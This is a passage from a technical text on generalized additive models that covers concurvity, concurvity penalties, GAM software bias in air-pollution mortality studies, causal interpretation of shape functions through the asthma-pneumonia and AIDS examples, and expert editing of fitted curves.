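For a GAM, the equivalent question is how well the other features' curves can reproduce one feature's curve. Kovács (2022), in *Feature selection algorithms in generalized additive models under concurvity*, describes three indices of this overlap for spline models, each ranging from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the effects can't be distinguished). One measures the worst case over all possible curves, another uses the fitted curves, and the third compares the sets of basis functions. He treats a feature as redundant if the chosen index exceeds 0.5, by analogy with a rule for linear models that applies when the other features explain half of a feature's variance. In a linear model with two features, this threshold corresponds to a correlation of 0.71 and standard errors 1.4 times as large as they would be if the features were uncorrelated, so the rule is fairly strict.

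Checking features in pairs can miss redundancy among three or more features. In a dataset on the strength of concrete, the amount of superplasticizer (an additive that makes wet concrete flow) depends on the ratio of water to cement. Kovács found that a selection method designed to avoid redundant pairs still kept superplasticizer, water and cement, because it did not check whether two features could jointly predict the third.

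### Two explanations of the same outcome

Kovács also constructed an example with seven features and a known formula. The features x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the rest follow from them:

- x₄ = x₂³ + x₃² + noise
- x₅ = x₃² + noise
- x₆ = x₂² + x₄² + noise
- x₇ = x₁x₂ + noise
- y = 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin(x₆) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the features and 0.5 in the outcome. Only x₁, x₅ and x₆ appear in the formula for y. But x₅ is almost exactly x₃², so a curve for x₃ shaped like x₃⁶ can replace the one for x₅.

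Zhang and colleagues fitted NAMs with different sets of features, using five random starts for each:

| Features in the model | Test error | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| x₁, x₅, x₆ | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| x₁, x₃, x₆ | 0.539 | 0.009 |

One of the two small models has a rising curve for x₅ and does not use x₃, while the other has a rising curve for x₃ instead of x₅. Their errors differ by about as much as those of two runs of the same model. The seven-feature model had the lowest test error even though four of its features are unnecessary, so choosing by test error would not have led to the formula.

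The two explanations can be distinguished in principle. Replacing x₅ with x₃ loses only the noise in x₅, which raises the lowest achievable error from 0.5 to about 0.5025. If both sets of curves were known perfectly, roughly 1,600 test cases would be enough to detect this difference. But the errors in the fitted NAMs were several times larger than the difference, so they hid it. The difference would shrink with less noise in x₅ and disappear with none.

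Both models support a true claim about the data, because y tends to rise with x₃ and with x₅. But neither model shows that the feature it leaves out is unrelated to the outcome.

### Penalising correlated contributions

Siems and colleagues try to reduce the problem during training. They add a penalty to the loss of any GAM that is trained by gradient descent:

loss + λR, where R is the average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of features

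The correlations are between the features' contributions, not the raw features, so two correlated features can both stay in the model if their curves turn them into uncorrelated contributions. If the features are independent, R is already close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect.

They prove that if every contribution in a model varies and no two are correlated, the model cannot contain contributions that cancel out completely. Suppose the centred contributions added up to zero for every case. Multiplying this sum by any one of them and averaging over the data would remove the products with other contributions, leaving only that contribution's variance. The variance would then have to be zero, which contradicts the assumption that every contribution varies.

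This proof does not make the curves unique. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are identical, spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the outcome equals x₁. Consider the curves

f₁ = 0.5x + 0.97(x² − 1/3)

f₂ = 0.5x − 0.97(x² − 1/3)

The two curves add up to x, so the predictions are perfect. Their correlation is zero to within rounding, so the penalty is also zero to within rounding. But the first curve falls and then rises, while the second rises and then falls. Any function scaled to have the same variance as x could replace the quadratic term, so infinitely many pairs of curves satisfy the penalty equally well.

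Siems and colleagues trained NAMs from 40 random starts on data with identical features. The models used both features without the penalty, but relied mainly on one with it, and neither feature was consistently favoured. The two contributions were uncorrelated but still had a clear nonlinear relationship, according to the paper's appendix. When the features had a correlation of 0.9 and only x₁ affected the outcome, the penalised models relied on x₁ more often than on x₂. In the example with Z and |Z|, the penalty lowered the correlation between the contributions from 0.92 to −0.03.

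The penalty also worked on a time series where the model's design caused the concurvity. NeuralProphet, a forecasting program, adds a daily cycle to a weekly one. If the weekly curve is flexible enough, it can contain any daily cycle repeated seven times, so the program can divide a daily pattern between the two curves in any proportion. With 400 waves in each curve, the unpenalised model produced large, fast waves that cancelled each other out. The penalty removed most of the correlation and increased the error only slightly.

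On Kovács's example, Siems and colleagues compared the penalty with an ordinary L1 penalty, which favours models that use fewer features. The table gives each feature's importance, again the average absolute height of its curve:

| Feature | No penalty | Concurvity penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (in the formula) | 0.129 | 0.132 | 0.106 |
| x₅ (in the formula) | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.037 |
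| x₆ (in the formula) | 0.097 | 0.125 | 0.147 |
| x₂ | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.000 |
| x₄ | 0.066 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Variance explained | 80.8% | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Average correlation R | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

They point out that the three correct features ranked highest with either penalty but not without one. However, the concurvity penalty left x₂ nearly as important as x₅, while the L1 penalty left no wrong feature with an importance above 0.009. The concurvity penalty also seems to have exaggerated x₅. In the true formula, x₅ contributes about 0.35 times as much as x₁. In the fitted models, this ratio was 0.33 without a penalty, 0.35 with the L1 penalty and 0.67 with the concurvity penalty. The model with by far the lowest concurvity therefore did not have the most accurate curves in this example.

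### What the penalty costs on real data

The most detailed test on real data used California house prices, with 60 random starts. The penalty lowered R from around 0.2 to 0.05, but it also raised the typical test error by about 10%, from about 0.58 to 0.64 (an increase of more than 20% in squared error). Siems and colleagues describe the model as still highly accurate, but it lost nearly as much accuracy as Agarwal and colleagues lost on the same data by using a NAM instead of an unrestricted network.

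The penalty did make some parts of the model easier to read. The contributions of population and number of households, which largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, were both small with it. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, hardly changed. The importance of most features also varied less from one random start to another.

For strongly correlated pairs, such as latitude and longitude, the importances fell into two clusters, apparently because different runs relied more on different members of the pair. Latitude and longitude are correlated because California runs diagonally from north-west to south-east, but you need both to specify a location. A penalty that discourages a model from using both can therefore remove real information, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

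R can also be low when one contribution is completely redundant. Suppose that one of ten contributions is exactly the sum of the other nine, which are independent and equally variable. Each of the nine has a correlation of only 0.33 with the sum, and the remaining 36 pairs are uncorrelated, so R is just 0.07. Kovács found that pairwise selection methods miss this kind of redundancy, and averaging over all pairs makes it even harder to see.

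### Uncorrelated curves that still depend on each other

Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated contributions need not be understandable. Their example is

y = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

where both features follow bell curves with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. They fitted NAMs with increasingly strong concurvity penalties. The contributions became less correlated but remained dependent in a nonlinear way, so it was still difficult to say what either feature contributed.

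They describe the individual effects of x₁ and x₂ as sloping downward, but this depends on how one writes the formula. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them, so

y = 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5|x₁ − x₂|

Now both individual effects slope upward. The two straight lines explain 97% of the variance in y, and the interaction explains the rest. A GAM with two rising curves would be a good summary, so failing to find the falling curves would not be a fault of the penalty. The example mixes concurvity with the separate problem of dividing an effect between curves and an interaction.

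The main objection still holds, because identical features lead to the same conclusion without any interaction. Curved shape functions can have zero correlation and still be dependent. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising all forms of dependence, for example with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects nonlinear relationships. But two smooth functions of the same feature can be independent only if one of them is flat. For identical features, the stronger penalty would force the model to drop one, and the choice would again be arbitrary.

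The concurvity penalty is best understood as a way to choose among models that fit the data equally well. It favours curves that do not cancel each other out, which makes the model easier to interpret but cannot make the curves describe the data more accurately. If the penalty starts to increase the error, that is a reason to think the curves have become less accurate.

### Air pollution and mortality

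Concurvity had practical consequences in 2002, when researchers discovered that GAM software had distorted estimates of how many people die from air pollution. Their studies compared the number of deaths on each day with the concentration of PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across. Season and weather affect both, so the researchers adjusted for them with a GAM such as

log(expected deaths) = α + β × PM10 + s₁(temperature) + s₂(date) + day of the week

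where s₁ and s₂ are smooth curves. Pollution gets a straight line, so its entire shape function is one number, β. Concurvity arises because temperature and date partly predict PM10. In Pittsburgh, the correlation between PM10 and the best additive prediction from those two features was 0.60.

Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, found that the default settings of the program S-Plus stopped the fitting too soon. The algorithm stopped when a round of backfitting improved the fit by less than 0.001, or after ten rounds. This is a problem when features are correlated, because the fit then improves slowly. For two straight-line terms with correlation r, each round multiplies the remaining error by r². At a correlation of 0.99, 82% of the error remains after ten rounds, but each round changes so little that the algorithm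 seems to have finished. The problem arose in models with at least two smooth curves, and here date and temperature are strongly correlated because temperature follows the seasons.

To measure the bias, they simulated 1,000 series of daily deaths in Pittsburgh, with a true increase of 0.51% for every 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre. The default settings overestimated the increase by 36% on average. A threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ and up to 1,000 rounds reduced the bias to 7%, and unpenalised splines in an ordinary regression reduced it to 2%. The bias under the default settings grew with concurvity and was proportionally larger for small effects.

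The same three methods gave these results for real deaths in 90 American cities:

| Method | Increase in deaths per 10 micrograms of PM10 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GAM, default settings | 0.41% | 0.05 |
| GAM, strict settings | 0.27% | 0.05 |
| Regression with unpenalised splines | 0.21% | 0.06 |

Stricter convergence settings reduced the estimate by a third, and unpenalised splines reduced it by about half. The association held up, since even the lowest estimate is 3.5 standard errors above zero. But the stricter settings alone shifted the estimate by nearly three times the original standard error, which does not include error from the algorithm stopping early.

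The roughness penalty probably explains part of the gap between the last two rows. It keeps the curves for date and temperature from absorbing all the seasonal variation, and the pollution term, which is linear and unpenalised, picks up some of the rest. When features are correlated, the least penalised term tends to absorb their shared effect.

Ramsay, Burnett and Krewski found a separate fault, which made the standard errors too small. *New Problems for an Old Design* (Samet, Dominici and colleagues, 2002), an editorial on that work, explains that the software's approximation failed when concurvity was high. *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality* (Dominici, McDermott and Hastie, 2004) shows that S-Plus treated the smooth curves as straight lines when it calculated the standard error of β. The correct standard error depends on how much variation in PM10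 the other terms leave unexplained. A straight line through eight years of dates cannot follow the seasons, so the program counted seasonal swings in PM10 as independent evidence about pollution. Stricter convergence settings could not fix this.

*A bootstrap method to avoid the effect of concurvity* reports a simulation in which, at a concurvity of 0.85, the program's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 71% of the time. Intervals from a bootstrap method contained it 95% of the time. If concurvity is the correlation used above for Pittsburgh, the linear formula gives almost the same result. Ignoring a correlation of 0.85 makes an interval 0.53 times as wide as it should be, and it would then contain the true effect about 70% of the time.

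The standard errors in the table barely changed because they are for an average over 90 cities. The model that produces this average divides the spread of the city estimates into sampling error and real differences between cities. As Samet and colleagues note, if the model underestimates the sampling error, it overestimates the real differences by about the same amount. Results for individual cities did not benefit from this offset.

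The discovery came while the US Environmental Protection Agency was reviewing its limits on particles. The agency identified nearly 40 published articles that needed reanalysis, which delayed the review. The new results appeared in the Health Effects Institute's *Revised Analyses of Time-Series Studies of Air Pollution and Health* (2003). In their 2004 paper, Dominici, McDermott and Hastie provided software for the correct standard errors and varied the flexibility of the curves for season and weather from a third to three times the usual amount. The estimated effect of pollution fell as the curves became more flexible, then levelled off. At three times the usual flexibility it was 0.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.35%. They add that if PM10 followed its seasonal pattern exactly, no method could estimate β, because all the information about β comes from days when PM10 departs from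 that pattern.

Other GAM software may have a related weakness. EBMs and NAMs often use early stopping to avoid fitting noise. When features are strongly correlated, how they share an effect may then depend on when training stopped as well as on the data. One can check this by training longer and seeing whether the curves change while the predictions stay the same.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on what the reader wants to claim. Dropping redundant features gives a smaller model whose remaining curves are more stable. In the concrete data, Kovács's method chose cement, blast furnace slag, water and age, which explained 84.4% of the variance in strength, compared with 88.1% for all eight features. He considers the difference insignificant, although the unexplained variance grew by about a third. Without superplasticizer in the model, the water curve also includes the effect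 of any superplasticizer that usually accompanies a given amount of water. The curve supports a claim about how strength varies with water in mixes like these, but not the claim that superplasticizer is irrelevant.

Grouping keeps all the features and reports their contributions as a sum. It is the safest option for claims about patterns in the data, because the data determine the sum much more precisely than its parts (as in the table of standard errors). For the five kidney measurements, a reader would learn that kidney function contributes about 1.0, without a breakdown that the data cannot support. The sum is reliable only for combinations of values that occur in the data. Grouping also fails when the question is about one member of the group. In the mortality studies, for example, adding pollution and season together would have hidden the effect of pollution, which the studies were meant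 to estimate.

A concurvity penalty removes large contributions that cancel each other out, which mainly helps with claims about the model. Users should compare the error with and without the penalty, and retrain the model from several random starts to see whether the effect moves from one feature to another.

Showing several models keeps readers from drawing overconfident conclusions about the data. A reader who sees both small models in Kovács's example will not conclude that either x₃ or x₅ is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues think that a single well-defined model may be enough for automating decisions, but that relying on one is risky when the goal is to understand the data. The models have to be shown separately. If half of them give the whole effect to one feature and half to the other, their average splits it evenly, which no individual model does.

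None of these remedies adds information about which feature is responsible for a shared effect. More data of the same kind adds it slowly, at the rates in the table, and adds none if the features are identical. Cases in which the features depart from their usual relationship are far more informative, such as batches of concrete with the usual amount of water but an unusual amount of superplasticizer.

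## When a shape function can be read as a causal effect

Batches of concrete with an unusual amount of superplasticizer help to separate its effect from that of water. But if engineers added the extra superplasticizer because the sand was poor, the curve for superplasticizer would partly reflect the effect of the sand. The curve could accurately summarise how strength varies in such data and still mislead an engineer who used it to decide how much superplasticizer to add.

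The engineer needs to know the effect of an intervention, a deliberate change to the feature that leaves its causes alone. A shape function instead shows how the model's score changes when someone enters a different value for the feature. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, illustrate the difference with students' grades. Suppose every extra hour of study raises a student's grade, and a teacher fits a model that predicts hours of study from grades. Entering a higher grade raises the predicted hours, but giving a student a few extra points does not change how long the student studied.

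### Confounders, mediators and selection

A curve can differ from the effect of an intervention for several reasons:

- A **confounder** is a common cause of the feature and the outcome. In a model of hospital readmission by Caruana and colleagues, high doses of several chemotherapy drugs raise the predicted risk. The likely common cause is cancer that is not responding to treatment, so withholding the drugs would not keep these patients out of hospital.
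- A **mediator** is a step on the way from the feature to the outcome. If living far from the city centre raises house prices because there is less crime, then crime is a mediator. A model that holds crime fixed leaves out this part of the effect of distance.
- **Selection** occurs when getting into the dataset depends on the features, the outcome or their causes. An intensive-care dataset contains only people who were ill enough for intensive care, and features that are unrelated in the general population may be related among them.

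### The back-door criterion

Causal diagrams make these ideas precise. Draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. A back-door path is any route from the feature to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the feature, whatever the direction of the later arrows. The other features in the model satisfy the back-door criterion if

1. none of them is a consequence of the feature, and
2. together they block every back-door path.

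Holding a common cause or an intermediate step fixed blocks a path that runs through it. A collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, already blocks the path, and holding it fixed opens the path. Adding a feature to a model can therefore create bias as well as remove it.

If the criterion holds, the average outcome after setting x₁ to a is

E[y | do(x₁ = a)] = the average, over everyone's other features, of E[y | x₁ = a, other features]

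where "do" marks an intervention. Zhao and Hastie point out that this is also the formula for partial dependence, one of the methods described earlier for summarising a complex model as curves. In a GAM, the partial dependence of the score is

β₀ + f₁(a) + average of f₂(x₂) + … + average of fₖ(xₖ) = f₁(a) + constant

The shape function equals the causal curve up to a constant if the back-door criterion holds and the fitted model is right. When the shape functions are centred, that constant is the intercept.

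With a logit link, this is true only of the average log-odds. Suppose half of the patients have a score of −2 and half have +2, and an intervention adds 1 to every score. The average probability rises from 0.50 to 0.61. The log-odds of that average probability rise by only 0.45, even though there is no confounding. To find the effect on the number of deaths, an analyst has to convert each patient's score to a probability before averaging.

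Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for a causal reading: a model that predicts well, enough knowledge of the causal structure to justify the back-door criterion, and a suitable plot. A GAM's shape functions provide the plot. For the model to be close enough to the truth, these functions have to meet the earlier conditions on identification, stability and omitted interactions. The data also need to include people who differ in the feature but are otherwise alike, or the averaged predictions will rely on extrapolation.

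The causal knowledge has to come from outside the dataset. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes that observational data alone cannot verify or refute the back-door criterion. Even a GAM that predicts perfectly on new patients could fail the criterion.

Zhao and Hastie make such an argument about air pollution and house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these features block all back-door paths. Under these assumptions, the partial dependence plots of three tree-based models suggest that pollution hardly affects prices until it reaches a fairly high level, where prices drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from an unmeasured confounder, and they recommend using such plots to suggest hypotheses for experiments or carefully designed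 studies.

### Why one model rarely suits every curve

Even when one curve in a GAM has a causal reading, the curve next to it may not. Epidemiologists know this problem as the Table 2 fallacy, because the second table of a medical paper often lists the coefficients of every feature in one regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain it with a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. In their diagram, age affects smoking, both affect the risk of HIV, and all three affect the risk of stroke. A model that contains all three features gives three coefficients with different meanings:

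| Feature | What its coefficient measures |
|---|---|
| HIV | The total effect of HIV |
| Smoking | The effect of smoking, except the part that works through HIV |
| Age | The effect of age, except the parts that work through smoking and HIV |

Smoking and age confound the effect of HIV, so the model has to include them. But HIV mediates part of the effect of smoking, so the model's estimate for smoking leaves that part out.

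Now suppose that something unmeasured, such as a stressful job, makes people more likely to smoke and to have a stroke. The coefficient for HIV is still correct because holding smoking and age fixed blocks the new path. The coefficient for smoking is now confounded, and the coefficient for age is biased too. Smoking is a collider between age and the job, so the two become related among people who smoke the same amount. If older people are more likely to smoke, a young smoker is more likely than an old one to have another reason for smoking, such as the job. Comparing old and young smokers then partly compares people with different jobs.

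Heat maps have the same weakness. Westreich and Greenland point out that the effect of HIV could really differ between smokers and non-smokers because of the unmeasured factor. In that case, persuading people to stop smoking might not change the effect of HIV.

"The Table 2 Fallacy" suggests fitting a different model for each total effect. The model for HIV would include HIV, smoking and age, the model for smoking would include smoking and age, and the model for age would include only age. A GAM's shape functions all come from one model, like the coefficients in a typical Table 2, so they may not all show total effects. The pneumonia model has curves for age and for several measurements of kidney function, so its age curve leaves out any harm that ageing does by weakening the kidneys. An analyst who wanted the total effects of all 46 features might need dozens of GAMs, each with its own causal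 assumptions.

The total and direct effects can have opposite signs, so a seller and a city planner could need different curves. In the Boston data, prices rise with distance from the main employment centres. Zhao and Hastie treat this as the total effect because a district's location is unlikely to be a consequence of its other features. When those features are held fixed, a random forest's predicted prices fall with distance, mostly close to the centres. People may be willing to pay more to live near their jobs, while crime may lower prices there.

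*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects on a model's output. These are the effects of changing one feature while the others keep the values they would have had anyway. A GAM's shape functions therefore always describe causal effects on the model's output, but they omit effects that pass through other inputs. For example, lowering a patient's fever might also lower their heart rate, and the temperature curve leaves out how that second change affects the prediction.

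### Asthma and pneumonia

The asthma term described earlier comes from a pattern that researchers first noticed in the mid-1990s while comparing methods for predicting deaths from pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that learned readable rules had produced the rule that asthma lowers risk, and the neural networks had presumably learned it too. The researchers knew how to correct that pattern in a neural network, but they chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could not tell what other patterns the networks had learned, which might have included a similar one for pregnant women.

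A simple linear risk score shows how the sign can reverse. Suppose that asthma adds 0.3 to the risk score and intensive treatment subtracts 1.0. Hospitals give this treatment to 90% of pneumonia patients with asthma and 20% of the others. If the model does not include treatment, the asthma term absorbs the difference in treatment:

0.3 − 1.0 × (0.9 − 0.2) = −0.4

The −0.4 accurately summarizes the data. If nothing else confounds asthma, it is also the total causal effect of asthma in hospitals that follow this policy, because treatment is a mediator. But a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk without intensive treatment, which asthma raises by 0.3. If hospitals followed the model and began treating patients with asthma no more often than others, the difference in risk would change from −0.4 to +0.3, making the model wrong.

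Adding treatment as a feature would give +0.3 in this example, but it might not work with real records. Doctors also give intensive treatment to patients who look very ill, and the data may not fully record how ill they look. Treatment is then a collider between asthma and severity. Patients without asthma have to be sicker to get intensive treatment, so among treated patients, asthma would look less harmful than it is. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract, describes another mechanism suggested by the doctors whom the researchers consulted. People with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, which a record of hospital treatment would not capture.

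Other features show the same pattern as asthma. In newer GAMs of data from the same pneumonia study, Lengerich and colleagues found that a history of chest pain lowered the predicted odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by about 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with chest pain or lung disease also get earlier and more aggressive care, but they wanted further investigation before changing those terms.

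### AIDS in intensive care

A surprising sign can also have a different cause. *Supplementary Material for Neural Additive Models* describes a NAM trained on intensive-care patients in MIMIC-II, in which having AIDS lowers the predicted risk of death. Doctors told the researchers that this was probably correct. AIDS is a relatively treatable reason for being in intensive care, so a patient admitted for it is probably not there for something more dangerous.

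Suppose, using invented numbers, that AIDS adds five percentage points to a patient's risk of death whatever the reason for admission. Of the patients with AIDS, 80% are in intensive care for a treatable infection that would otherwise have a 10% death rate, and 20% are there for conditions that would otherwise have a 30% death rate. Their overall death rate is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 35% = 19%. Patients without AIDS are all there for the more dangerous conditions, so their death rate is 30%. Patients with AIDS therefore die less often, even though AIDS raises the risk for each of them.

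The pattern depends on who is in the dataset. Among all residents of a city, AIDS would be associated with a higher risk of death. The lower score is appropriate for predicting deaths among patients already in intensive care, and raising it would make those predictions worse. The asthma model, by contrast, was meant to help decide who should be admitted, and its predictions depended on how hospitals had made that decision before.

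The supplement concludes that GAMs in general "are not causal models" and that their plots do not show what lowering a patient's fever or blood pressure would do. It still offers causal explanations for several other shapes. It attributes a drop in risk at high bilirubin levels to dialysis and other critical care, and the blood-pressure jumps discussed earlier to treatment. These explanations are guesses, and the earlier simulation with a smooth blood-pressure curve casts doubt on the one for the blood-pressure jumps.

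### Risk jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues try to learn from confounding by treatment. If doctors start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number, the risk curve may jump or peak there, which could show where patients get treatment too late.

Suppose that untreated patients have a 10% risk when a blood measurement is 2, that this risk rises by five percentage points per unit, and that the risk with treatment is always 20%. The best threshold for treatment is 4, where the two risks are equal. If doctors wait until 5, patients between 4 and 5 face a higher risk than they would with treatment, and the observed risk climbs to 25% just below 5 before dropping to 20%. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the observed risk peaks and then falls gradually. The researchers simulated eight combinations of treatment benefits and treatment rules and obtained both shapes.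 The simulations show that thresholds can produce such curves, but not that they produced the ones in hospital data.

The real data came from pneumonia patients in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988 and from three versions of MIMIC, which cover intensive care at one hospital, with 24,509 to 76,540 hospital stays each. The researchers fitted EBMs with 100 rounds of bootstrap sampling. They searched the curves for jumps with the likelihood test described earlier and for peaks by detecting where the slope changes sign. They ignored valleys because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle.

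Several curves changed between versions of MIMIC. In the oldest version, risk rose sharply as blood urea nitrogen went from 20 to 35, but it rose much less in later data. Jumps at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother, but one at 80 remained. The researchers attribute these changes to better clinical practice, although changes in the patients or in record-keeping could also alter the curves.

The treatment records are better evidence, especially for the fall in risk at high sodium levels described earlier, where patients above 155 have a lower risk than those at 145. Treatment and risk match less closely for creatinine. In the newest data, risk is highest between 3 and 5 and falls at higher levels, while the use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3, where risk is already near its peak, and again at 6. People on long-term dialysis for chronic kidney disease can also have very high creatinine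 without being acutely ill, so they may account for part of the fall.

Lengerich and colleagues suggest that giving such treatments to more patients with moderately high creatinine might save lives. This is a claim about an intervention, and in their own simplified model, treating patients too early can increase risk. They acknowledge that only prospective studies can establish the causal link. Evidence of several kinds would support it:

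- Treatment and risk should change at the same value, as they roughly do for sodium.
- Patients just below and just above the threshold should be alike in other respects. If they are, comparing them gives the effect of the treatment for patients near the threshold.
- The jump should be in a different place in hospitals with a different threshold, and it should move when a hospital changes its rule.
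- In a randomised trial, patients just below the threshold who get the treatment early should do better than those who do not.

The last test is the most direct because random assignment removes the back-door paths. Without random assignment, a jump in the shape function is a reason to examine how a hospital treats patients near that value.

### Editing curves to match expert belief

Since anyone can redraw a GAM's curves, an expert who finds a causally misleading one can change it. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021), in *GAM Changer*, present an interactive tool for this and demonstrate it in a hypothetical scenario with the pneumonia data. Doctors make three edits:

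- The predicted risk plunges for patients over 100, so the doctors raise it to the level for patients aged 98 to 100. This edit affects 28 of 5,000 test patients and turns two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowers accuracy by 0.0004.
- The predicted probability of death jumps by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, so they replace the curve from 81 to 87 with a straight line.
- They change the contribution of asthma from −0.2 to 0.

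The accuracy figures don't help much in judging such edits. The test patients went to the same hospitals as the training patients, so those with asthma also benefited from intensive treatment. A correct estimate of their risk without treatment would therefore look like an error on the test data. Setting the term to zero is a compromise that still underestimates the risk. In the linear example, the right value for an admission decision would be +0.3, but neither the plot nor the data without treatment records could supply that number.

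An effect removed from one feature's term can remain in the terms of other features. Suppose that 10% of patients have asthma and that 80% of them use an inhaler, which nobody else does. If the original model had split the −0.4 between asthma and inhaler use, zeroing the asthma term would leave part of it in place. Deleting the asthma feature and retraining would be worse, because inhaler use would then get a term of −0.39. The model would still underestimate the risk for most patients with asthma, and reviewers would no longer have an asthma plot in which to notice the error.

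The actual pneumonia model also has features for wheezing and chronic lung disease, so a doctor who edits the asthma term should check these too. *GAM Changer* helps by listing the features whose distributions differ most between the affected patients and the training data. For example, it shows that the edit for patients over 100 mostly affects women. The tool also records every edit and lets users undo it, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot stop people from introducing harmful biases. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a follow-up paper, describes how physicians on the research team edited models of pneumonia and sepsis. It also reports a study with data scientists, which suggested that the tool was easy to understand and enjoyable to use but did not show that the edits benefit patients.

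A much larger edit comes from earthquake engineering. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, studied 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake. The ground had spread sideways at 3,055 of them, which happens when shaking weakens wet soil, often near a river. Their EBM had five features and a heat map for each of the ten feature pairs.

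Some of its shapes contradicted physics. Groundwater less than 0.7 metres below the surface lowered the predicted risk, although shallow groundwater leaves more soil saturated. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and the ground had spread at just two of them. Very strong shaking also lowered the risk. The researchers suspect that a missing feature, such as soil type, kept the ground at these sites in place. They changed the model as follows:

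1. For groundwater depth and shaking, they chose the parts of each curve that agreed with physics and fitted an S-shaped curve to them that moves in only one direction.
2. For distance to the river, they drew a single step by hand.
3. For the three heat maps that combine these features, they added up the new curves and rescaled the sum to the range of the original heat map. They replaced every cell that differed from this sum by more than 40% of the range.

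The edits made the predictions worse on the test sites:

| | Original EBM | Edited EBM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms, as a share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed cases, as a share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edited model corrected 56 of the original errors and made 109 new ones. Hsiao and colleagues call the loss acceptable because the new explanations agree with physics. One of their examples is a site 90 metres from the river that experienced strong shaking but did not spread. The original model classified it correctly, and its heat map for distance and shaking contributed −3.7. In the edited model, the same term contributes +3.2 and the prediction is wrong.

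If soil type is the missing cause, shaking and groundwater serve as stand-ins for it in the original curves. This helps to predict what happened in Christchurch but could fail in a city with different soil. The edited model might do better there, but the study does not test it on another earthquake. Physics supplies only the direction of each curve, while its height still comes from the same data and may be confounded by soil type.

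The method has two further weaknesses. First, the replaced cells of the heat maps contain a sum of single-feature curves that are already in the model, so the model counts the same effects twice at sites that fall in those cells. This may have caused some of the new false alarms. Second, the researchers left elevation alone because they had no physical explanation for its effect and thought it might stand in for soil type or nearness to the river. The heat map for elevation and shaking, the most important term in the original model, therefore still contains anything the model had learned about soil through elevation.

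Experts can also impose their knowledge during fitting. *ParamBoost* (2026) lets them require a curve to move in one direction or to bend in only one way. The other curves can then adjust to the constraint, which may limit the loss of accuracy. But if the constraint forbids a pattern in the data, the curve of a correlated feature can reproduce it, as the curve for inhaler use did in the asthma example. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) takes a middle course by training a full EBM and then removing or adding terms on an expert's advice, even though this may reduce accuracy.

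### The use of a causally wrong curve

Defenders of GAMs can reply that a curve does not have to be causal to be useful. The asthma plot correctly showed what the model had learned, and that was enough to alert the researchers to a dangerous pattern. Wang and colleagues report that the drop in risk after age 100 also appears in random forests and XGBoost models of the pneumonia data, where it is harder to find. Caruana and colleagues claim only that their plots raise questions for further analysis to answer.

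This reply is right about claims that concern the model, and it is a good reason to prefer a GAM to an equally accurate black box. But the plot does not show why a curve has the shape it does. The pneumonia model's age curve jumps at about 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues list overfitting, correlated features, interactions, unmeasured variables and real changes such as retirement as possible reasons. Each would need a different response, and a real change would be a reason to leave the curve alone.

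People also tend to investigate only the curves that surprise them. The asthma term stood out because it had the wrong sign. In the linear example, if hospitals had given intensive treatment to 50% of patients with asthma instead of 90%, the term would have been 0.3 − 1.0 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0. The model would still have underestimated the risk of sending these patients home, but the plot for asthma would have been flat, so nobody would have had a reason to ask about treatment.
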